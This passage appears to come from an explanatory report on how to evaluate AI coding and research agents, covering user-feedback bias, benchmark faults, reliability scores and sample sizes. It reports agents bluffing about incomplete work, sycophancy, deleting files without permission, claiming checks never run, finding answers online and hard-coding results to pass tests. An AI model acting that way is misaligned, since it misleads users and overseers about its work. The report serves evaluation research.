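observed success rate = s × r₁ / (s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀).

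This equals s when r₁ and r₀ are equal. If they differ, two models are still ranked in the correct order as long as the ratio r₀/r₁ is the same for both. Random assignment can't guarantee either condition, because users decide whether to respond after seeing the model's work. Collecting more sessions narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove any bias.

The easiest remedy is to publish each model's response rate. In the example, the rates are 14% for A and 10% for B, a difference that should make readers suspicious of the 17-point gap. But equal response rates don't prove that a comparison is sound. Suppose model C also succeeds in 60% of tasks, and 20% of its satisfied users and 5% of its dissatisfied users respond. Its overall response rate is 14%, the same as A's, but its observed success rate is 86%.

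An analyst can also calculate how much the missing answers could change each success rate. For A, 860 of the 1,000 outcomes are unknown. Its success rate is 6% if all of those tasks failed and 92% if they all succeeded. B's limits are 6% and 96%. These bounds require no assumptions about the users who didn't answer, but they are too wide to show which system is better.

A modest assumption narrows them. The formula above implies that

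true odds of success = observed odds × r₀/r₁.

If dissatisfied users are between one and three times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, A's success rate is between 43% and 69%, and B's is between 60% and 82%. The ranges overlap, so the clicks don't show which model is better, despite B's 17-point lead.

Reweighting can correct for differences that the site has recorded. Suppose a model completes 80% of 500 coding tasks and 40% of 500 research tasks. If 20% of the coding users respond and 5% of the research users do, the site receives 100 answers about coding and 25 about research, and the observed success rate is 72%. Giving each coding answer a weight of 5 and each research answer a weight of 20 restores the true rate of 60%. The correction works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at the same rate within each kind of work. It would not help with A and B, since their users'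 response rates depend on satisfaction.

The most reliable remedy is to judge sessions whether or not the user responded, though a random sample may be enough. Of A's 860 silent tasks, 540 succeeded, so an engineer who checked a random 100 would find about 63 successes. Applying that share to all 860 and adding the successes reported in the 140 answers gives an estimated success rate of about 60% for the whole 1,000. The same check on B's silent tasks would also give about 60%, so the false gap would disappear, apart from chance variation. A company has an easier option than a public website does, because it can require its own staff to answer.

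### When the system changes the model

Arena also sometimes replaces a model mid-session when it is about to fail. The analyst then has to decide which model to assign the session to.

Clinical researchers face similar problems when patients change drugs during a trial. They call anything that happens after treatment begins and affects the outcome or its interpretation an "intercurrent event". The clinical-trial guideline ICH E9(R1) requires an estimand to specify the population, the treatment, the outcome variable, the summary measure and how researchers will handle intercurrent events. Zhang applies the same five-part definition to agents, whose intercurrent events include infrastructure failures, running out of steps or tokens, and loading a skill but then ignoring it.

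Suppose the system assigns 1,000 sessions each to A and B. It replaces A in 200 of A's sessions, and the substitutes complete 100 of those. A completes 600 of its other 800. The system replaces B in 20 of B's sessions, and the substitutes complete 10 of those. B completes 690 of its other 980.

| How the analyst counts switched sessions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Under the model first assigned | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
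| Not at all | 600 of 800 (75%) | 690 of 980 (70%) |
| As failures | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 690 of 1,000 (69%) |

Every row uses the same records, but the result is a tie, a five-point lead for A or a nine-point lead for B, depending on the row. The first row follows intention-to-treat analysis, the usual practice in randomised trials, and is a reasonable measure of what Arena's visitors experience.

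Counting only the sessions in which the assigned model did all the work makes the comparison unfair, even though it seems to isolate the model's own ability. A's remaining 800 sessions exclude the 200 in which it was about to break down, while B's 980 probably include many that were just as difficult. Crediting the switched sessions to the substitutes would also be unfair, because those sessions had already gone wrong when the substitutes took over.

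If our team has no substitute model, it should care more about the last row. Even that row is only an approximation, because the system switches when it predicts a failure, and A might have recovered in some of those sessions. To interpret a published score, the team would need to know how the analyst counted switched sessions and how often the system replaced each model.

Spending limits raise the same problem. If the team can afford only $5 per task, it should stop each agent at $5 during the trial and count unfinished work as a failure. Dropping sessions above $5 afterwards would leave each model with only the tasks that cost it $5 or less. On Arena's *Coding Index* of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) had a median cost of $33.11 per task, so this would probably discard most of its work.

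The team's full estimand might then be the difference between model A and the team's current assistant in the share of tasks whose results are still in use two weeks later. The population would be all coding and research sessions that the team's engineers start, run in the team's own harness with the $5 limit. Timeouts, crashes and unfinished work would count as failures.

### Approval without success

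The two-week delay in that definition matters because, even if everyone responded, some users would approve work that was incomplete or wrong.

In its launch study of Agent Mode, Arena examined requests with several explicit parts. Agents covered every part 58% of the time and left a part incomplete 34% of the time. In the other 8%, they dropped a part and presented the result as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". Users who don't check every part may approve these results.

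Approval can therefore penalise honesty. Suppose systems A and B each leave 20 of 100 tasks unfinished. A reports this every time, and the users disapprove. B conceals it, and the users notice only 5 of the 20. If users rate every task, A's measured success rate is 80% and B's is 95%, although they completed the same number of tasks.

Users may also like behaviour that is bad for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had made the model too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

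Before its release, the model had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and A/B tests, which are randomised experiments on live users, suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results from users. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' reactions had therefore helped both to shape the model and to justify its release. A larger A/B test with the same outcome would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

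In other cases, the user gets what they want and someone else is harmed. On 3 December 2026 Arena published its first safety ranking of agents, which covers 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes the test. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each model five times on each request, in a sandbox cut off from the internet, and other models graded the results.

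On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They complied with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five runs. A person who wanted help with fraud would presumably approve of an agent that provided it, so compliance would raise the agent's Task Completion score.

The test also shows why reading only the agent's final message is not enough. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused in the end but had already taken some action. Models complied 26.9% of the time when they started by calling a tool, compared with 2.1% when they started with text. The ranking is a preview. It has no real users pressing the agent to continue, and it doesn't yet include closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

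Records of what people do with the work can be better evidence than their clicks, but these records need checking too. Agent Mode users downloaded files more than 50,000 times in one week around the launch. A download might mean that the work was good, or that the user was taking unfinished files elsewhere. Arena offers a special download link as a workaround for sessions that have become unusable. When a user connects a GitHub repository, the agent submits its changes for the user to review and merge. Merging is probably a stronger sign of success than approval, since the user is putting the changes into their own project. For our team, a payment fix that is still in place two weeks after merging would be even stronger evidence.

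### Reviewing whole sessions

Arena's Alignment Index measures how often agents commit three kinds of failure that Arena's other signals can miss. An agent may act beyond the user's request or permissions (unauthorised action), attribute to the user something that the evidence contradicts (false attribution), or claim to have completed a task when it hasn't (deceptive completion). The index began on 8 October 2026 with 27 models and 90,000 real sessions.

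Arena reported that newer generations of models did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

The original index relied on users' objections to find failures, which is a poor way to measure deception. Suppose system A falsely claims to have finished the task in 6 of 100 sessions and users object in 4 of those, while system B does so in 10 of 100 and users object in 3. B deceives users more often but looks more honest because its false claims are harder to notice.

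On 17 November Arena began having language models review every sampled session in full, including the tool calls and their results. It uses judges from several laboratories and flags a session only if a majority agree. This should reduce the influence of any judge that favours its own maker's models. Such favouritism is a risk, since Arena had earlier found that language models prefer their own answers more often than people prefer those answers.

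Majority voting can reduce errors considerably if the judges make their mistakes independently. For example, if three such judges each miss 10% of real failures and wrongly flag 10% of good sessions, the majority's error rates are both 2.8%. Voting doesn't help if all three misread the same sessions.

When failures are rare, even a small error rate can make many of the flags false. If 3% of sessions contain a real failure, one such judge would flag about 12% of sessions, and roughly three in four of those flags would be false. A majority vote among judges with independent errors would flag about 5.6%, about half of them falsely. People therefore need to check a sample of the flagged sessions before anyone treats the published figure as a model's true failure rate.

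The update also set clearer rules for ambiguous cases. In one of Arena's examples, a user asks about the status of a newsletter, and the agent schedules it. This counts as an unauthorised action, since asking about a task doesn't give permission to do it. In another, the agent offers options A and B, the user types "continue", and the agent proceeds as if the user had chosen A, which counts as a false attribution.

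The example of deceptive completion is more debatable. A user asks for slides that include everything in their notes, and the agent hands over slides that cover seven of the eight points. Arena counts the handover as a false claim of completion, even if the agent never uses the word "done". This is a reasonable measure of whether users can rely on the finished work, but it doesn't show that the agent knew about the omission. A high rate of deceptive completion may therefore reflect carelessness as well as deliberate deception.

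Most models had higher measured failure rates under the new method, but the models in both versions ranked in broadly the same order. The increase doesn't mean that the models got worse, because full reviews found failures that users had missed, and the new rules counted some sessions as failures that had previously passed. Arena made both changes at once, so readers can't tell from the published increase how many failures users had missed.

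### Weighting the signals

The Alignment Index remains separate from the main Agent Arena Index, which gives equal weight to its four signals. Equal weighting is easy to explain, but it is a judgement about how much each signal matters. In the example below, A is better at completing tasks and pleasing users, while B is better at taking corrections and using the command line.

| | Model A | Model B |
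|---|---|---|
| Task Completion | +12 | +4 |
| Praise vs Complaint | +8 | +4 |
| Steerability | +4 | +6 |
| Bash Reliability | 0 | +14 |
| Average with equal weights | +6 | +7 |
| Average with half the weight on Task Completion | +8 | +6 |

B leads with equal weights. A leads if Task Completion counts for half and the other three signals share the rest equally.

Published scores show similar reversals. On the *Coding Index* of 22 November, GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) led Gemini 4 Carbon (High) by 1,313 points to 1,291, but trailed it on Task Completion by 1,277 to 1,293. If the index is a plain average of the four signal scores on the same scale, Gemini would take the lead once Task Completion had more than about 68% of the weight. Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) narrowly leads Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) on Task Completion, but by the same calculation that signal would need more than 96% of the weight to put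 Sonnet ahead overall. Fable's lead over Sonnet therefore appears less sensitive to the choice of weights than GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini, though random error could still affect either comparison.

Equal weights don't give the signals equal influence. Task Completion, Praise vs Complaint and Steerability all depend largely on users' reactions, so a model that people enjoy working with can gain on three of the four signals. Signals that differ more between models also move the average more. In Arena's table of 52 models, the largest effect was about 40 points on one signal and about 20 on another.

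Dividing each signal by its standard deviation would have given them all equal spread, making Tool Hallucination as influential as the others. Most models had nearly perfect records on that signal, within a point of one another, so trivial differences there would have counted as much as large differences in completed work.

A company can choose more meaningful weights by estimating how much it loses from each type of failure. Suppose an engineer loses 40 minutes to each failed task and ten seconds to each failed command. Completing four more tasks in every hundred would save 160 minutes, as much as avoiding 960 failed commands. These estimates will be rough, so the team should check whether its preferred model still ranks first when the estimates change.

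Some failures, such as deleting payment records, are too serious to average with the rest because no amount of praise would make up for them. Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, which describes how a Princeton University project evaluates agents, weights consistency, predictability and robustness equally in its reliability score, but reports safety separately because it is a different kind of quality. Our team could do the same by setting a maximum rate of unauthorised actions and using the weighted average only to choose among the models that stay within it.

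## Scoring agents on fixed tasks

Users sometimes approve a fix to a payment system that later breaks. With a fixed task set, a grader checks the work, so the result doesn't rely on what a user notices. The tasks and the grader still have to be well written, and audits of a leading coding benchmark have found serious faults in both.

### From an old bug to a score

Suppose the team's engineers turn the payment bug into a task. They restore the code to its state before the fix and write the request they would have given an agent. The tasks in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, were made in much the same way from resolved problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

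Each attempt needs a clean copy of the code, with every file and library the task requires, so that one model's changes can't affect the next model's run. Mistakes in this setup can easily make a task look difficult. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a collection of hard agent tasks, warns that a task no leading agent can solve is often broken, perhaps because its instructions contradict the grader or a file is missing. The team can catch many of these faults by grading its engineers' fix, which should pass, and the unrepaired code, which should fail.

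For code, the grader is usually a set of tests that the model can't see. In SWE-bench, some tests fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after a correct fix, and these catch changes that break something else. An attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

The organiser then chooses a harness and a limit on time, money or steps. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* allows up to 20 hours for each of its 34 tasks, one of which is to rewrite the version-control program git in another programming language. The limit can decide whether an attempt counts. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, looked at 81 runs that had hit the time limit and found that 22 had already produced a patch (a set of code changes) that passed the tests. A team should count those runs as successes if it would use whatever the agent had written by the deadline, but not if it needs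 the agent to finish and report back.

### One success and several in a row

Agents don't get the same result every time, so each task needs several runs. Let pᵢ be the chance that a model completes task i on one attempt. Then

success on one attempt = the average of pᵢ over all tasks,

success on all of k attempts = the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks,

provided that repeated attempts at a task are independent. A model with an 80% chance on every task succeeds four times in a row with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. For ten in a row, the figure is 11%.

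The single-attempt score doesn't determine the other one. Here are three models that all score 80%.

| Model | Chance of success on each task | One attempt | All four attempts | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every task | 80% | 41% | 99.8% |
| B | 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 80% | 56% | 98.7% |
| C | 100% on four tasks in five, 0% on the fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% |

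Model C is the best choice for work that nobody checks, such as issuing refunds overnight, because the team can learn which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those. Model A is better when a reliable test can identify a successful attempt. The team could run it four times on the payment bug and almost always get a working fix.

To estimate success on all k attempts, it is tempting to raise the observed success rate to the power k, but this gives too high an answer on average. If a model succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

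(c choose k) / (n choose k).

With six successes in eight runs and k = 4, this gives 15/70, or 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%.

### When correct work fails the tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability, but in the six months to February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers examine each one.

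Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three problems in a mathematics library. The request describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

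About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, barely above the best score at the time. Much of the apparent room for improvement was therefore probably in tasks that an honest attempt could not reliably pass.

Some models passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that the request didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed it knew of the parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the request for some tasks, so they must have seen those tasks in training.

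Faulty tests lower scores and training exposure raises them, but the errors don't cancel out. If faulty tests affected every model equally, they would mostly narrow the gaps between models. Exposure varies between models, and it helps most on the faulty tasks, where passing requires a detail that the model couldn't work out. A higher score may therefore reflect more memorization of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores, urged other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure.

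### When bad work passes

A patch can also pass every test and still be one no project would want. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers, who decide which changes enter their projects, did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

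The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, of which the maintainers accepted only 68%. It then divided the acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 points below the test score. Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

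METR did not treat this as a limit on what the models could do. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer ones may write patches that maintainers like better. The study is more useful as a warning against treating a test score as the share of problems an agent can handle for a team.

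METR also had the maintainers review patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI's 59.4% is not directly comparable, because OpenAI studied only tasks that a strong model kept failing and counted any test that could reject correct work, even if nobody had submitted such work. As models improve, faulty tests cause a larger share of their failures. Suppose the tests reject all correct work on 16 of 100 tasks. A model that can solve 40% of the tasks will fail about 66, including about six that it solved correctly, while a model that can solve 95% will fail about 20, including about 15 that it solved correctly.

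### Grading whether a patch is fit to merge

Hiring maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. The coding company Cognition instead has maintainers write down their standards in advance. It launched its benchmark, FrontierCode, in June 2026 to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, patches are graded using hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, which covers correct behaviour, side effects, style and the project's conventions.

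The current version is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted share of the remaining marks. A score of 45.5% is therefore an average across solutions, not the percentage of patches fit to merge. For example, an agent would score 45.5% if half its solutions passed the blocking criteria and those solutions earned 91% of the marks on average.

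| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

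In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The new version separates the models much more clearly, with the same eight spanning 28 points, up from 11. Cognition has an interest in the result because SWE-2 is its own model, but SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

FrontierCode 2.0 deliberately checks for work the request doesn't mention. For example, a request may report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough agent should fix both. SWE-bench's wide tests also check for unstated work, and OpenAI counted that as a fault. I think the two positions are compatible, because a careful developer would find the second copy of the bug by reading the code but couldn't guess that the graders also wanted two unrelated problems solved. Many cases will fall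 between these two, and scoring them depends on the benchmark authors' judgement.

Writing the criteria in advance also commits the benchmark to one maintainer's standards. Another maintainer might well judge the same patch differently, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project made, often because reviewers had found a flaw in the original. The benchmark's standard is therefore sometimes stricter than the project's own.

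### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The team can't tell from a score alone whether a model solved a task or found a way round it. Someone has to read the logs, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) did on a large scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). They began the project because results from different laboratories were hard to compare. Only two of the nine benchmarks they chose had ever been run on four or more of their selected models in the same harness.

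Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. Running them in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. Raising a model's reasoning effort, which uses more computation, left its accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

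They then used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts and failures, and checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases, an agent had found the official answer online. Other agents had written plausible results into their code to pass the tests. Some agents did things that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Under the usual scoring, an agent that gives up and an agent that leaks a customer's card details both get zero.

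The logs also revealed faults in the tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, though that didn't necessarily cause the failure. One benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if the agent couldn't find an answer, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer with a flag set to "false". Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer. In a customer-service benchmark, the official harness included real test questions in its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they discarded those runs.

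A team can also learn from logs what to change. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, METR (2026) describes a task that allowed only a few queries to a function. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results. Judged by pass rate alone, this would just look like a weaker model, but a better instruction might prevent it.

### Measuring reliability separately

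Princeton HAL scores reliability apart from accuracy, as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Part of consistency is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p̂ is the share of K runs that succeed and s² is their sample variance, the task's score is

1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and with negative results raised to zero. The sample variance divides by K − 1 instead of K, so whenever the runs disagree, s² is larger than p̂(1 − p̂) and the score is zero. Four successes in five runs therefore score zero, the same as one success in five, while five failures score 1. Averaged over all tasks, the measure is just the share of tasks on which every run agrees. An agent that always fails gets full marks, so readers need the success rate alongside it. The rest of the consistency score covers how similar the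 agent's successful runs are and how steady its use of time and money is.

Predictability measures how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.80 if it always states 100% confidence and 0.84 if it always states 80%. It could score higher by being more confident on the tasks it gets right. Predictability matters to a team that plans to have an engineer check only the doubtful results.

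The project measures robustness as the fraction of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, the input changes format or someone rewords the request. An agent whose accuracy drops from 60% to 48% scores 0.8.

The separate safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious its violations are. A minor violation has a weight of 0.25 and a severe one a weight of 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 40% of tasks therefore scores 0.9, and so does one that commits severe violations in 10%. Our team would not regard these agents as equal if the severe violations included deleting payment records, so it should look at frequency and severity separately.

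### How much of the score belongs to the harness

*HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Berkeley and Arena, tested how much a coding score depends on the harness. The researchers combined seven models with three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source Pi). Each of the 21 combinations attempted the same 60 tasks three times. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of small bug fixes, and half from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers limited every run to 100 turns and calculated costs from one price list so that discounts and subscriptions wouldn't distort them. They also cut off internet access for the bug fixes.

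Changing the harness barely affected the success rate, but it could make similar results up to five times as expensive. With only 30 tasks per benchmark, the study could easily miss a difference of a few points. The bug fixes also come from the same public source as SWE-bench Verified, and if a model has memorized a fix, the harness is less likely to affect the result.

However, larger or less exposed task sets have given similar results. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes a Shandong University study of five models in three harnesses on nearly 500 tasks. The most elaborate harness and the simplest were equivalent to within five percentage points, although the third did worse. Switching harnesses changed the result on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. A team that tries each harness once on a few hard problems could easily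 mistake this variation for an improvement.

Arjmandi used private tasks and found no clear average advantage for a laboratory's own harness over a neutral one. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness scored 9 points lower than the neutral one on 61 tasks from real code projects, but nearly 24 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so this difference needs a new test.

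Unlike these studies, *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness helped about as much as choosing the best model. The most likely explanation is that its harnesses varied more in quality than the three capable ones Pan and colleagues compared. HAL's results fit this explanation, since harnesses built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues also found that Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in the other, so the choice of harness could change which of two models ranked higher.

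If model A in Claude Code beats model B in Codex CLI, the team can credit the combination of model and harness, but not model A alone. Testing both models in one harness removes that ambiguity, though it only measures how they perform in that harness. Among mature harnesses, a ranking by success will probably carry over reasonably well, but a ranking by cost may not.

### Task length as a common scale

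Scores from different task sets aren't comparable, because 50% on easy tasks may take less ability than 20% on hard ones. METR puts results on one scale by timing skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of the form

odds of success = (h / t)^β,

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even.

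*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

With a 27-hour horizon, half of the model's attempts at three days' work fail, so the team can't hand over that much and expect it back finished. If β were 1, the model would reach 80% success on tasks of about 7 hours and 90% on tasks of 3 hours. The tasks are largely software work with checkable answers, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a supplier report the model could write. The figure also depends on the harness and token budget. When METR measured horizons in Claude Code and Codex, it warned that it might not have allowed them enough tokens.

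### Fixed tasks compared with live sessions

The team can run a fixed task set before any engineer has used the new model, and repeat it whenever the harness changes. Every model gets the same tasks, so a given difference is easier to detect than in live sessions, and the team can check the files and tests if someone disputes a result. A repeat run may not test the same model, though, because some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found.

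Fixed task sets cover much less of what people ask AI systems to do than Agent Arena does. All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects. Most requests to Agent Arena's models aren't about coding, and many have no test that a program could run.

Fixed tasks also become outdated quickly. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives results for seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench. On version 2.1, all seven score between 81% and 93%, and SWE-2 is first. On version 4, they range from 8% to 58%, and SWE-2 is fourth, 31 points behind GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who looked only at version 2.1 would have seen little difference between the models and ranked SWE-2 above three that beat it on version 4.

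Most fixed task sets have no user. A live user can correct an agent before it fails a task, but SWE-bench has no one to answer an agent's sensible questions. Simulated customers, like those in τ-bench, partly fill this gap, but they don't lose patience or change their minds the way people do. A fixed task set is therefore a better guide to an agent that will work alone overnight than to one an engineer will supervise.

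The team could reduce the problems of exposure, coverage and age by building tasks from its own recent work. The team's private payment code is unlikely to be in any model's training data, and each month the team could replace the oldest tasks with bugs it had repaired that month. It would need to rerun the current assistant on every new set to avoid mistaking harder tasks for a worse model.

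## Sample size, error bars and cost

Any comparison of A and B will put one of them ahead, even if they are equally good, because luck affects every vote, session and task. The team should therefore decide on the smallest difference it cares about and calculate how much data it needs to detect that difference. The same formula applies to votes, live sessions and fixed tasks, but the amount of data required differs greatly between them.

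### The same planning problem for each method

Researchers usually plan for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The significance level is the chance that the test reports a difference when A and B are equal. Power is the chance that it detects a true difference of the planned size. Together they imply

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d², or about 7.85 × V / d²,

where n is the number of observations, d is the true difference and V is the variance of each observation. Halving the difference quadruples the data needed.

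Suppose A leads B by 10 points on Arena's scale. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a win rate of 51.44%, so d is 0.0144. Without ties, each vote has a variance of about 0.25, and the team needs about 9,500 direct votes between A and B. If 30% of the votes were ties, each counted as half a win, and the win rate stayed at 51.44%, the variance would drop to about 0.175 and the team would need about 6,600 votes.

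For live sessions, suppose A completes 51.44% of its tasks and B completes 50%. The team has to estimate both rates, and each estimate has its own error, so V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The team therefore needs about 19,000 tasks per model, or 38,000 in all.

With a fixed task set, the two models tend to fail the same hard tasks. If their results have a correlation of 0.6, V is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, and the team needs about 7,600 tasks.

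| Evidence | Difference of 1.44 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct votes, no ties | 9,500 votes | 780 votes | 200 votes |
| Live sessions | 19,000 tasks per model | 1,600 per model | 390 per model |
| Fixed tasks, correlation 0.6 | 7,600 tasks | 630 tasks | 160 tasks |

All these figures assume independent observations, rates close to 50%, one run per fixed task, and a usable outcome from every live task. If only one user in ten clicked a button, the team would need ten times as many live tasks.

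The vote figures also apply only to direct battles between A and B. On a leaderboard, most of the evidence about two models comes from their battles with others. If A and B never met, and each faced only equally strong opponents whose scores were already known exactly, the difference between their scores would again contain two errors, one from each score, and each model would need about 19,000 votes. By the same reasoning, Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes would give an interval of about ±22 points at best for a model's score, or ±18 if 30% of the votes were ties.

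A point of preference and a point of success are different quantities, so the first row of the table doesn't prove that votes are more efficient. If perfect judges always chose the answer that succeeded and declared a tie when both succeeded or both failed, a 1.44-point lead in success would produce a win rate of only 50.72%, or a 5-point lead on Arena's scale.

### Comparing two models on the same request

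When models A and B attempt different tasks, one may get easier tasks by chance. Random assignment makes the comparison fair on average, but chance differences in difficulty still add noise. Giving both models the same task removes this noise, since an easy task is easy for both.

Suppose the team has 500 fixed tasks and each model completes half of them. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the team treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the models' results on each task have a correlation of 0.6, both models succeed on 200 tasks, both fail on 200, and they disagree on 100. Only those 100 tasks affect the difference, so its standard error is √100 / 500, or 2 points. With the same runs and 80% power, the paired analysis can detect a difference of 5.6 points and the unpaired analysis can detect one of 8.9 points.

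*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this task-by-task calculation and calls for organisers to publish the differences between models, their standard errors and the correlation between scores. Readers can't work out the paired error from two scores and their separate intervals alone. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates how many tasks are needed to detect a given gap, and lets the analyst specify how strongly the two models' results are correlated through shared task difficulty.

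Pairing doesn't remove the randomness within each run. A model that solves a task 60% of the time will still fail it on 40% of attempts. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but it doesn't show how the models would do on other tasks. Once a model's results on each task are fairly stable, the team gains more by writing new tasks than by repeating old ones.

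### Mixing two rankings for one user

Online platforms can pair results in live use through interleaving. They show each visitor a single list that mixes search results from two versions, and count which version's results people choose. In an ordinary A/B test, each visitor sees results from only one version.

*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2025) describes how Airbnb does this. The company needed a faster test because A/B tests of new ranking algorithms took weeks. Its users typically travel only about twice a year and may search for days before booking.

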